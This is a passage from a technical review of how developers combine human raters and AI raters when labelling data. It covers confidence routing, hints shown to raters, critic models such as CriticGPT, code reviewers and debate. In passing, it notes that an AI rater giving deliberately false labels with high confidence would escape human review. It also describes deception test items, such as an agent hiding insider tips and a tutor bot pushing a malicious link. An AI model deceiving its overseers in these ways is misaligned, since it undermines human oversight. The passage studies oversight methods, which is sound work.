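The overall gap between people and the AI rater doesn't explain the different results, since it was smallest in the study by Shi and colleagues, where routing still helped little. People's accuracy on the AI rater's low-confidence items is more informative. When Jain and colleagues ran a second round with unaided raters on the low-confidence sentences, individuals were right 71.3% of the time where the AI rater was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. On the low-confidence items in the study by Xu and colleagues, the figures were 43.5% and 19.3%.

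Part of this difference comes from the question format. The fact-checking study scored only two answers, so whenever the AI rater was wrong, the other answer was right. Someone guessing at random would have corrected half of the AI rater's mistakes. Many of Xu and colleagues' items had several options or asked for a written answer, so a rater could reject the model's wrong answer and still give another wrong one.

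Jain and colleagues also had a single task and an AI rater trained for it, so low confidence meant much the same thing throughout. In the mixed datasets, its meaning varied. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on questions about cultural knowledge, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. When they disagreed on a set of reasoning problems, Sonnet was right 17 times and people 11 times. A single confidence threshold would send both kinds of item to people, although people did better only on the cultural questions.

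How the items were selected may also have mattered. The fact-checking sentences came from ordinary use of a chatbot, and the AI rater was highly confident and usually right about most of them. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. This may have left a larger share of questions that models get wrong with high confidence, though neither study tested that explanation.

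Routing has worked best so far on questions that a web search can settle, such as fact-checking questions. Three of the four extra correct answers in Xu and colleagues' study came from web research questions, and routing between Sonnet and unaided raters gained up to 5 points on a similar set used by Shi and colleagues. A developer with another kind of task should first have people label a few hundred low-confidence items that have gold labels, and adopt routing only if the people beat the AI rater on those items.

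### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold never sends people an item on which the AI rater is confidently wrong. In the fact-checking study, only the AI rater's labels counted for 1,638 sentences, and the published percentages imply that about 125 of those labels were wrong. These errors made up about 61% of those left after routing, and better human raters could not have corrected any of them.

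Asking the model the same question several times doesn't solve the problem, because the share of answers that agree only measures how consistent the model is. A model with a firm misconception makes a systematic error, giving the same wrong answer each time. On the unsafe tasks in SafeAgentBench, Shi and colleagues found 39 cases in which Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times while people were right, and the router kept Sonnet's answer in all of them. There were 18 such cases with Gemini.

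The items a model gets wrong with high confidence may be the most important ones for safety work. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini remained highly confident on SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be carrying out a hidden harmful task, although it was right on only 59.4% of them. An AI rater that deliberately gave false labels could also report high confidence, and a router that relied on its scores would not send those items to people.

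Developers can at least measure the problem by also sending people a random sample of the items the model is confident about. If careful judges check 300 of them and find that 8% of the labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 11%. This corrects only the errors in the sample, but developers can use the results to judge whether the threshold is safe and which kinds of item need a different rule.

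### Other ways to choose the items

Some researchers look for signs of error inside the model. A probe is a small program trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Shi and colleagues tested probes on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internal workings can be inspected. They also trained a small addition to the model that uses the question, reasoning and answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct.

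On two sets of deception items from the earlier study, this addition had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement among five answers. Its advantage came from cases where the model made the same mistake every time. On the full range of tasks, the two methods were statistically tied. None of the trained methods consistently produced more accurate final labels than the better single source.

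To decide which questions to send to people, a developer needs to predict both where the AI rater will make errors and whether people would do better. Shi and colleagues therefore trained another probe on both human and AI results to predict, from the question alone, which source to use. It sent 95.8% of the questions to people. Among the rest, Qwen correctly answered 36 that people would have got wrong, and got 23 wrong that people would have answered correctly. This gave 13 more correct answers than using people for everything, out of more than 3,000 questions, and hardly reduced the human work.

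A router can also use an item's content to decide where to send it. Xu and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-5-mini caught different kinds of deception. In one dataset, people recognised when a chatbot posing as a tutor was trying to obtain a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned observations like these into written rules and asked GPT-5.4-mini to use them to choose between people and AI for each question.

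The rules did not work well on the new items. Averaged over the eight datasets, the router was 1.1 points less accurate than the AI rater alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 4.6 points more accurate on a test of whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and 6.9 points less accurate on the cultural questions. It also applied the rules inconsistently. When the researchers added eight worked examples to the instructions, the router changed its choice of rater on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzles as mechanical work when it sent them to people and as formal reasoning when it sent them to the AI.

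A second model can also check the first one's labels. In Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT), described by Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *ACT as Human*, one model labels every item, and a second model, the critic, uses the item and its label to estimate the probability that the label is wrong. People then review the labels the critic rates most likely to be wrong until the budget runs out. Because the critic makes its own estimate, it can flag a label that the first model gave with complete confidence.

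Lin and colleagues tested the method on six sets of images, short texts and questions about medical scans, using models from 2024 such as GPT-4o. The method usually worked best when the critic and the labeller were different models, although GPT-4o did nearly as well criticising its own labels. Critics also did better when they reasoned step by step before estimating the chance of an error. For a new task, Lin and colleagues advise testing several models on a small set of human-labelled items, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the runner-up as the critic.

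People reviewed between 10% and 34% of the items, depending on the dataset. On five of the six datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2 percentage points of models trained entirely on human labels.

However, ACT treats the human label as the truth, which assumes that human review never replaces a correct label with a wrong one. This assumption is reasonable for sorting photographs of cars, but it would fail badly on the hardest items in Xu and colleagues' study, where people were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

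A critic may also miss errors that it shares with the model it checks. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's results correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's, while people's results correlated at only 0.41 with either model's. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Developers who use a critic should therefore still have people check a random sample of the labels it accepts.

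## Choosing what hint to show the rater

When developers send people the items that an AI rater is unsure of, they can also show them part of its work. This is risky because the AI rater is often wrong on those items. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, it was wrong on 39.5% of them. Its conclusions could therefore mislead people, although its evidence could still help them.

### From search results to pre-filled answers

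Hints differ in how much of the judgement the model has already made. For the earlier claim about strawberries and vitamin C, a rater might see, from least to most leading:

- search results: the queries the model ran and the pages it found
- quoted evidence: the few passages the model selected, such as a food table listing 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g
- reasoning: an argument from that evidence, for instance that adults need only 40 mg a day
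- several candidate answers: "accurate" and "inaccurate", with a short case for each
- a verdict: "accurate"
- a verdict with confidence: "accurate", 95%
- pre-filled subtasks: smaller questions that make up the larger one, with the model's answers already entered for the rater to accept or change

The order is approximate, because reasoning can make a conclusion obvious without stating it, and a subtask that the model leaves blank is less leading than a verdict. But hints further down the list generally leave the rater less to work out and make it easier for the model's mistakes to end up in the label.

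### Measuring both effects of a hint

Under-reliance and over-reliance occur on different items, so developers should measure a hint's effect separately where the AI is right and where it is wrong, using items with gold labels, then combine the two:

change in accuracy = (share of items where the AI is right × change there) + (share where it is wrong × change there)

A loss where the AI is wrong indicates over-reliance, and mistakes that remain where it is right indicate under-reliance.

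Shi and colleagues tested two hints on their safety-related items. For one of them, Claude Sonnet proposed up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items, and on these the three-person votes were 7.3 points more accurate with the hint than without it. On the items Sonnet got wrong, the votes' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a loss of 16.1 points. The overall change was

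0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

For the other hint, Gemini split each item into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Gemini alone was right on 63.4% of the items. The votes gained 11.5 points on those and lost 14.4 on the rest:

0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = +2.0 points

The subtasks raised the overall accuracy of the votes from 62.5% to 64.5%, but people corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. The items that only people got right made up 13.2% of the total without hints and about 8.0% with the subtasks. The accuracy of a perfect router between people and Gemini would therefore have dropped from 76.6% to about 71.4%. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the perfect router's accuracy dropped from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

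Routing also removes much of a hint's benefit. A router already uses the AI's label for many of the items the AI gets right, so better human answers on those items don't change the final label. Shi and colleagues simulated a router that used a rater's answer only when the rater was more confident than the model. The gains from hints largely disappeared, but the candidate answers still lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on the items Sonnet got wrong. The subtasks lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the items Gemini got wrong, which could be due to chance. The subtasks also made raters more confident, so the router chose people's answers more often.

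How much a hint helps depends on the choice of items too. Suppose a hint raises accuracy by 10 points on items where the AI is right and lowers it by 15 points where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on 88% of items, the hint raises overall accuracy by 7 points. If the developer sends people only items on which the AI is right 60% of the time, the gain is zero. Developers should therefore test a hint on the items that people will actually receive.

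The formula divides up a difference between two groups but can't show what caused it. Shi and colleagues collected their labels in separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning raters to those studies. On the robot-safety items, for example, 11 people worked unaided and 43 worked with subtasks. Candidates and subtasks also came from different models, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast between these two hints is due to the model.

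Two technical problems almost led the researchers to the wrong conclusion. Some older labels had slipped into the unaided group, so on one dataset it had about seven raters per question, while the hinted group had about three. Votes among more people are more accurate, so the hints looked worse than they were. On another dataset, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because raters had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none of the answers given with subtasks. This accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on that dataset. The researchers corrected both problems. Anyone comparing hints should check that each group has the same number of usable labels per item.

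### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They assigned each rater to one of ten groups, which all worked over the same period. One group worked unaided, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the fact-checking assistant's output. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

Unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time. (A chart caption gives 69.3%, but the lower figure fits the study's other results.) Raters who saw search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. No other hint produced a statistically significant improvement. Raters who saw search results alone were right 68.7% of the time, and this hint slowed them down the most. The improvement apparently came from the model's selection of a few relevant passages.

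Evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong:

0.605 × 8.0 + 0.395 × 2.5 = +5.8 points

That matches the overall difference apart from rounding. The 2.5-point rise could be chance, so the safe conclusion is that evidence did no measurable harm where the AI was wrong, possibly because the model sometimes found good sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

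Adding the model's reasoning and verdict had much larger effects, raising accuracy where the AI was right and lowering it where the AI was wrong. Where the AI was right, these raters reached 86%, the best result for any hint and about 15 points above unaided raters. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, only 2.5 points above unaided raters. That implies they were right on about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters.

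The finding that evidence helps is promising but not conclusive. Its p-value was 0.023, so a difference this large would appear about 2.3% of the time if evidence had no effect. But the researchers compared nine hints with the unaided group, and if none of the hints had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this large could be as high as 19%.

### How much of the gain was practice

Jain and colleagues then ran an extra round with the evidence hint to collect enough labels for majority votes. The majority votes were right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided votes collected at the start of the study. Combining the new votes with the AI's labels for the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, up from 89.3% when unaided raters labeled the low-confidence sentences.

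Evidence may account for less of the extra 2 points than this comparison suggests, because raters with the hint had more chance to practise. The unaided votes came from the first wave of the study, while the extra round was open to everyone who had already taken part.

A third wave showed how much raters could improve without any hint. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the low-confidence sentences, individual accuracy over the course of the study was:

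| Round | Hint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second wave | none | 67.3% |
| Second wave | evidence | 73.3% |
| Extra round | evidence | 75.1% |
| Third wave | none | 74.1% |

By the third wave, unaided raters were within a percentage point of the raters who had seen evidence in the extra round. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Routing reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it, a difference of about four of the 1,918 sentences.

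Unaided raters in the third wave thus achieved half of the 2-point gain. They had fewer votes per sentence than the first wave (about 3.6 compared with 5.5), which probably lowered their result, but they had also practised for longer than the raters in the extra round. Practice could explain half of the gain or more, but the extra round had no unaided group, so the exact share is unknown.

The apparent effect of practice may partly reflect other changes. Less accurate raters may have dropped out between waves, and some of those who stayed may have seen the same sentences before. The second wave is the best test of whether evidence helps less experienced raters, because its groups worked at the same time. It suggests a gain of between 1 and 11 points for individual raters. The third wave suggests little or no gain for experienced raters.

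The most leading hint, the AI's full output including its verdict and confidence score, became harmful in the third wave. Raters who saw it were right on 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences, 4.1 points below unaided raters. Routing with their votes reached 88.9%, so the developer would have done better to show them no hint. The formula predicts this as raters improve, because the hint can then correct fewer errors when the AI is right and overturn more correct judgements when it is wrong.

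### Candidate answers

A hint can show several candidate answers instead of one verdict, which might be safer because the rater still has to choose. Xu and colleagues tried this on their 122 low-confidence test items, giving raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%.

Most of the gain came from items the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the model was wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance:

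0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = +9.9 points

Even when the model's answer was wrong, raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues describe as over-reliance. The hint did not help these raters correct the model, but on average they did no worse than unaided raters on the same items.

The hint helped much less when raters voted. Majority votes were right on 35.2% of items without the hint and 38.5% with it, a difference of four items. Voting added 6.8 points to individual accuracy without the hint but only 0.2 points with it, probably because the suggestions led raters to make the same mistakes, which voting can't remove. In the fact-checking study, where raters saw quoted evidence, voting still raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%.

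Candidate answers helped most when they made an answer easy to check. A rater who had missed a detail in a long story could go back and look for it once the model proposed an answer. Candidates did harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions. A careful person could solve these, but raters could skip the work by accepting a wrong suggestion. Xu and colleagues also found that raters tended to settle on the first suggestion when the second was correct.

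Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by putting the candidates in random order and hiding the model's confidence. Even so, when Sonnet preferred a wrong candidate and another was right, raters usually missed the right one. Of the raters who chose a listed candidate in these cases, only 11% picked the right one on a test of deception, and 16% on a test of which reply a user had preferred.

The explanations may have revealed which answer Sonnet favoured. In one transcript, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The gold label was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's case for "deceptive" was that the agent had tried "to obscure the true basis for the trade", while its case for the correct answer mentioned only "partial disclosure". All three raters who saw both cases chose "deceptive",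 although they were less confident than the unaided raters.

The quality of the candidates also matters. On web research questions, votes were 26.3 points less accurate with Sonnet's candidates than without them. The model that produced the hints had no access to web search, though the AI rater in the comparison did. On 120 questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, both of the study's hints raised accuracy by more than 30 points. A developer who chose a hint by its average effect across such different tasks would choose the wrong one for some of them.

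### Splitting the task into parts

Pre-filled subtasks are meant to reserve human effort for the parts of a question that are difficult for the model. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini divided each item into about nine subtasks, answered them and gave a confidence score for each answer. Raters had to answer the subtasks that scored below 0.8, about 20% of the total, and could change the model's answers to the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

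This worked best on questions that require several separate facts. Raters could look up one missing fact at a time and leave the model to connect them. On 20 web research questions, the method was 55% accurate, compared with 45% for unaided votes and 30% for the model alone. On 11 extremely hard academic questions, the method produced two correct answers, while unaided raters and the model alone produced none.

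Accuracy in reading comprehension rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on 16 items, but this gain is weaker evidence about the raters. The model sent them almost none of the subtasks, and it also scored 62.5% when it worked alone. Most of the gain probably came from replacing people's answers with the model's.

The method failed at detecting deception. Unaided votes were right on 9 of 17 transcripts, while the subtasks led to a wrong answer on all 17. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about things like removing weeds and deterring cats. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the raters were never asked to judge that.

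Results were also poor on 12 graduate-level science questions, where accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%. Many of these questions required considering several constraints together. On some, the model answered every subtask with high confidence, sent none to people and reached the wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model stated the overall objective and explained how each subtask related to it. The collapse on deception did not recur. On their main deception dataset, votes with subtasks were right on 48.0% of test items, compared with 46.9% for unaided votes.

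Their raters, however, still had little to do except review the model's work. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them. In one case, three raters had to choose between two replies to a worried writer. Gemini had already answered a series of smaller questions for them, and it favoured the wrong reply on the questions about empathy and overall quality. All three accepted Gemini's choice, although all three raters who worked without its help had chosen correctly.

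Pre-filled answers can mislead raters even when the model's final answer is correct. One item asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater started from a different pre-filled name and date and ended with a different wrong director.

### Suggested labels and biased tests

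Developers of text classifiers suggested labels to raters before today's language models existed. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) asked 54 crowd workers to sort messages to a telephone company into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints" for a message about dropped calls. Some workers saw the full list of categories in alphabetical order. Others first saw the five categories to which a small model assigned the highest probabilities, each with a bar showing its probability.

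Workers were right 72% of the time without help, 79% with suggestions from a weak model, and 78% with suggestions from a stronger one. Only the improvement with the weak model was statistically clear. The weak model's top suggestion was right on 44% of messages, and the stronger model's was right on 59%. The stronger model was no more useful, partly because workers followed its mistakes more often. When the top suggestion was wrong, workers chose it 26% of the time with the stronger model and 11% with the weak one.

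Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weak model's frequent, confident mistakes made people more suspicious. If so, hints may become more dangerous as models improve, because raters have fewer reasons to check them. The experiment was small and used much simpler models than today's, so it can only suggest this. But the other studies found that people still rely too much on current models.

Following a suggestion causes a further problem when developers use the labels to test the model that made it. The fact-checking results show how large the effect could be. On the low-confidence sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Scored against individual labels from unaided raters, it would appear to be right about 58% of the time:

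0.605 × 0.713 + 0.395 × (1 − 0.615) = 0.58

As in the earlier formula for agreement, the second part of the sum covers shared mistakes. For raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, the same calculation gives

0.605 × 0.86 + 0.395 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.74

The AI's apparent accuracy would rise by about 16 points without any change in its answers. A developer measuring a model should therefore collect the test labels from people who haven't seen that model's verdicts.

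### Reducing over-reliance

Raters in the fact-checking study over-relied on the assistant, following its wrong verdicts despite warnings. Jain and colleagues told raters during training that the assistant made mistakes, repeated the warning beside its output and marked each verdict as possibly incorrect. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so we cannot tell whether the warnings reduced over-reliance.

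Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right. Unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, possibly because the bonus made them more careful with hard items. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

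Hiding the model's confidence is easy, since the developer can still use the score for routing, but the evidence that hiding it helps raters is mixed. In the second wave, the harm from a verdict shown with a confidence score was barely statistically significant, and the harm from a verdict alone fell just short of significance. This difference is too small to show that the score had an effect. When the verdict came with reasoning, raters over-relied on it whether or not they saw the score. The model's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, so even low scores gave little protection. Practised raters did significantly worse than unaided ones only when the full output included the score, but they also did slightly worse when the score was left out.

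A more promising remedy is to ask raters for a label before they see the hint. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance on an AI's advice. Jain and colleagues, who cite that paper, and Shi and colleagues both propose the remedy for labelling, but neither team tested it.

Recording the rater's label both before and after the hint would let the developer see how often the hint corrected a mistake and how often it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The developer could also keep the first label as an independent judgement for voting or for testing the model. But raters would lose any time the hint would have saved, and they may rush the first answer because they know help is coming. They may also become attached to that answer. Xu and colleagues found reading questions on which people seemed to reject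 a correct suggestion because they had already formed a strong opinion.

Developers can check for over-reliance during a project by planting wrong hints among the ordinary ones. The best ones to plant are mistakes the model really made on gold items, because invented errors may be easier to spot. A second group should label the same items without hints, so that the developer can tell whether raters followed the hint or would have made the same mistake anyway.

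In the fact-checking study, raters were wrong on about 38% of the AI's errors when unaided and about 55% when they saw its reasoning and verdict. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 140 labels from each group. None of these studies tested whether planted errors also make raters more careful. The comparison by Desmond and colleagues suggests they might, but raters who see too many bad hints could start to ignore the good ones. The developer should therefore include gold items with correct hints in the same check, and repeat the check as raters gain experience or whenever the model changes.

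## Using machine critiques and debate to judge long outputs

Most experiments with hints used short items, such as a single sentence or a multiple-choice question, so the rater knew what to check and needed evidence. Someone judging a long program, report or argument has to find the flaw first. One wrong line can ruin a program of several hundred lines, and neither search results nor a verdict without an explanation would help a rater find it.

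A critique is a hint in which a model quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. A user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". A critic model named CriticGPT quoted the line containing this check and warned that someone could get around it by giving another folder a similar name. A rater who had overlooked the problem could confirm it by trying a folder called "/safedir-old".

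### From critique to label

A labelling project can use critiques in four steps:

1. A model, called the critic, reads the output and lists the flaws it suspects, with a quotation and a short explanation for each.
2. The developer filters out duplicates, trivial complaints and doubtful comments, and keeps the few most serious ones.
3. The rater tests each remaining comment, for example by running the code or reading a cited source, and marks the flaw as real, trivial or invented.
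4. The rater searches the rest of the output for flaws the critic missed, then labels the whole.

The developer can measure the critic on gold outputs, whose flaws are already known. Recall is the share of known flaws that the critic flags, and precision is the share of its comments that are right. Suppose the outputs contain 10 known flaws and the critic makes 12 comments, 6 of which each identify a different flaw. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 50%. If it makes 24 comments and identifies 8 flaws, recall rises to 80% but precision falls to 33%, and the rater has to dismiss 16 false comments instead of 6.

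The developer should calculate the same figures for the rater's final list, because raters can reject true comments and accept false ones. The developer should also include some gold outputs with no known flaws, to measure how often the critic and the rater report flaws in good work.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

It is hard to train a critic on ordinary answers because nobody knows how many flaws they contain. A rater comparing two critiques may not notice that both missed something. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to spot.

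The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, knowing what a good critique had to mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic. Critics trained without the altered programs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for. But the inserted bugs were more serious and harder to find than bugs that raters had caught in their ordinary work, and CriticGPT learned to leave out some kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

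An inserted flaw can also turn out to be harmless. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used models to insert one methodological flaw into each of a set of proposals for machine learning experiments. People with graduate training in the field saw both versions and an explanation of the flaw, and judged 44 of 210 flaws ambiguous or invalid. In most of these cases, they agreed that the method had changed but not that it was clearly worse. Because the sample favoured difficult items, the estimated share for the full set is lower, at about 14%. A critic trained on ambiguous or invalid flaws could learn to criticise reasonable choices.

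### How many false alarms to accept

A critic that makes more comments tends to catch more flaws and invent more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages flagged

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The researchers could not say which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

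OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they decided which comments it should make:

value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real flaw saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Checking a comment with a 60% chance of being right then saves 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes on average. If the chance is 25%, checking it loses 5 minutes on average.

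Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. For automatic checks during training, where nobody has to read the false alarms, they preferred to catch as many errors as possible. A labelling project pays its raters to check comments, so it can probably tolerate more false alarms than a programmer would, as long as the raters keep checking carefully.

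### The CriticGPT study

CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. The human reviewers came from the contractors who trained ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When they worked with CriticGPT, they started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them.

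On programs with inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than human reviewers did. On bugs that raters had caught in their ordinary work, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 62.8% of the time. They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the 60.4% result as people with help outperforming those without it. That figure measures how often contractors preferred the aided critique, where 50% would be a tie, rather than how many labels were right.

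People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The people helped by removing false comments, so the teams' critiques included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided people. OpenAI also reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

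The researchers tried a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one rater had already called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The first group included only answers the critic had flagged, so the difference partly reflects its ability to find flawed answers. Convincing but false critiques may also have led raters to lower some ratings.

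Only one of the experiments measured label accuracy directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running any code. Critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy, because the critic could not find the bugs either.

### Code review since CriticGPT

The newest AI code reviewers can search a whole project and run parts of it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 changes to public software projects that had each introduced a known bug. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its five highest-ranked comments on each change. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

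Opus 5's top comment caught 42% of the bugs, its top three caught 63% and its top ten caught 77%. A developer could therefore show raters only the first few comments and still cover most of the bugs that the top ten catch. The study did not measure how many of the other comments were false.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but no such team took part. Human reviewers had originally caught about half of the bugs before the change was accepted and missed the rest. The calculation credits people with all of the first half and adds the model's 64.2% of the second:

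0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 64.2 = 82.1%

It assumes that people who read the model's comments would still find everything they had found alone. An earlier trial suggests that they might not. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs containing inserted flaws. Unaided reviews found a median of half the flaws. Other reviews started from ChatGPT comments that covered 42% of the flaws on average, and these also found half. If developers had accepted every correct comment and still found half of the remaining flaws, they would have reached

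0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%

Part of the shortfall may have arisen because ChatGPT and the developers noticed the same easy flaws. But developers with the ChatGPT review also looked in fewer places, and their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for unaided reviews. Current AI reviewers are much stronger than ChatGPT was then, so they would leave fewer flaws for people to overlook.

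Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the critique only after they have finished their own search. Programmers may not like this order. In a trial at WirelessCar Sweden, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred having the model lead the review from the start to asking it questions as needed.

Developers sometimes judge a critic by how often people act on its comments, which takes less work than finding all the flaws in a set of outputs. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, projects adopted 16.6% of AI code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. These rates are poor substitutes for a gold set because people can act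 on a false comment or ignore a true one.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides which answer is right. Exposing weaknesses in the other's case helps a model win, so the rater sees criticism of both answers. The method depends on a true answer being easier to defend than a false one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review early experiments that asked people about short stories they had not read. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates, including ones in which each side spoke only once, did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for one answer, when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Debaters who can quote a hidden text give the judge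 new facts, so the 2023 result may have come partly from information rather than argument. Like Parrish and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found no gain from a one-turn debate in their sentence-level fact-checking study.

Carro and colleagues ran the newest experiments with human judges, collecting 507 judgements. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges answered before and after reading the debate. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

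Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, who was as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is modest for a question with two options. Going by the percentages, 92 people judged the debates, which gives that figure a margin of error of about 10 points. Judges were therefore not clearly more accurate after debate than chance, or than the people who heard a single adviser.

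Two other groups read debates before discussing them. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups was about 10 points. Discussion with other judges afterwards added almost nothing.

A single adviser can help more than a debate when the adviser is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two methods on claims about Covid and climate, using models as judges. Advisers produced larger gains, but the judges' accuracy fell sharply when an adviser argued convincingly for the wrong answer. A developer who doesn't know whether the adviser is right may prefer the smaller but safer gain from debate.

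### Is checking easier than finding?

Critiques and debate both rely on people being able to recognise flaws they could not have found themselves. Tufano and colleagues tested this by giving some developers a review that correctly described every inserted flaw. These developers usually reported all the flaws, compared with half for unaided developers. However, the review contained no false comments, so someone who accepted everything without checking would also have scored 100%.

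The complete review did not save time either. Developers who had it took an average of 57 minutes, compared with 42 for those working alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Developers with the review still had to understand each comment and compare it with the code.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared checking answers with collecting more of them. Some people answered exam questions, others judged pairs of those answers, and others judged pairs of critiques. On mathematics questions, accuracy was 66.3% for answering, 82.5% for judging answers and 90.6% for judging critiques. Because each later judge drew on the work of several other people, the researchers also compared the methods at equal effort. A vote among people who had each answered the question alone was right 81.8% of the time, almost 9 points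 below the people who judged critiques. Across all five subjects, judging critiques was 2 to 9 points more accurate than voting.

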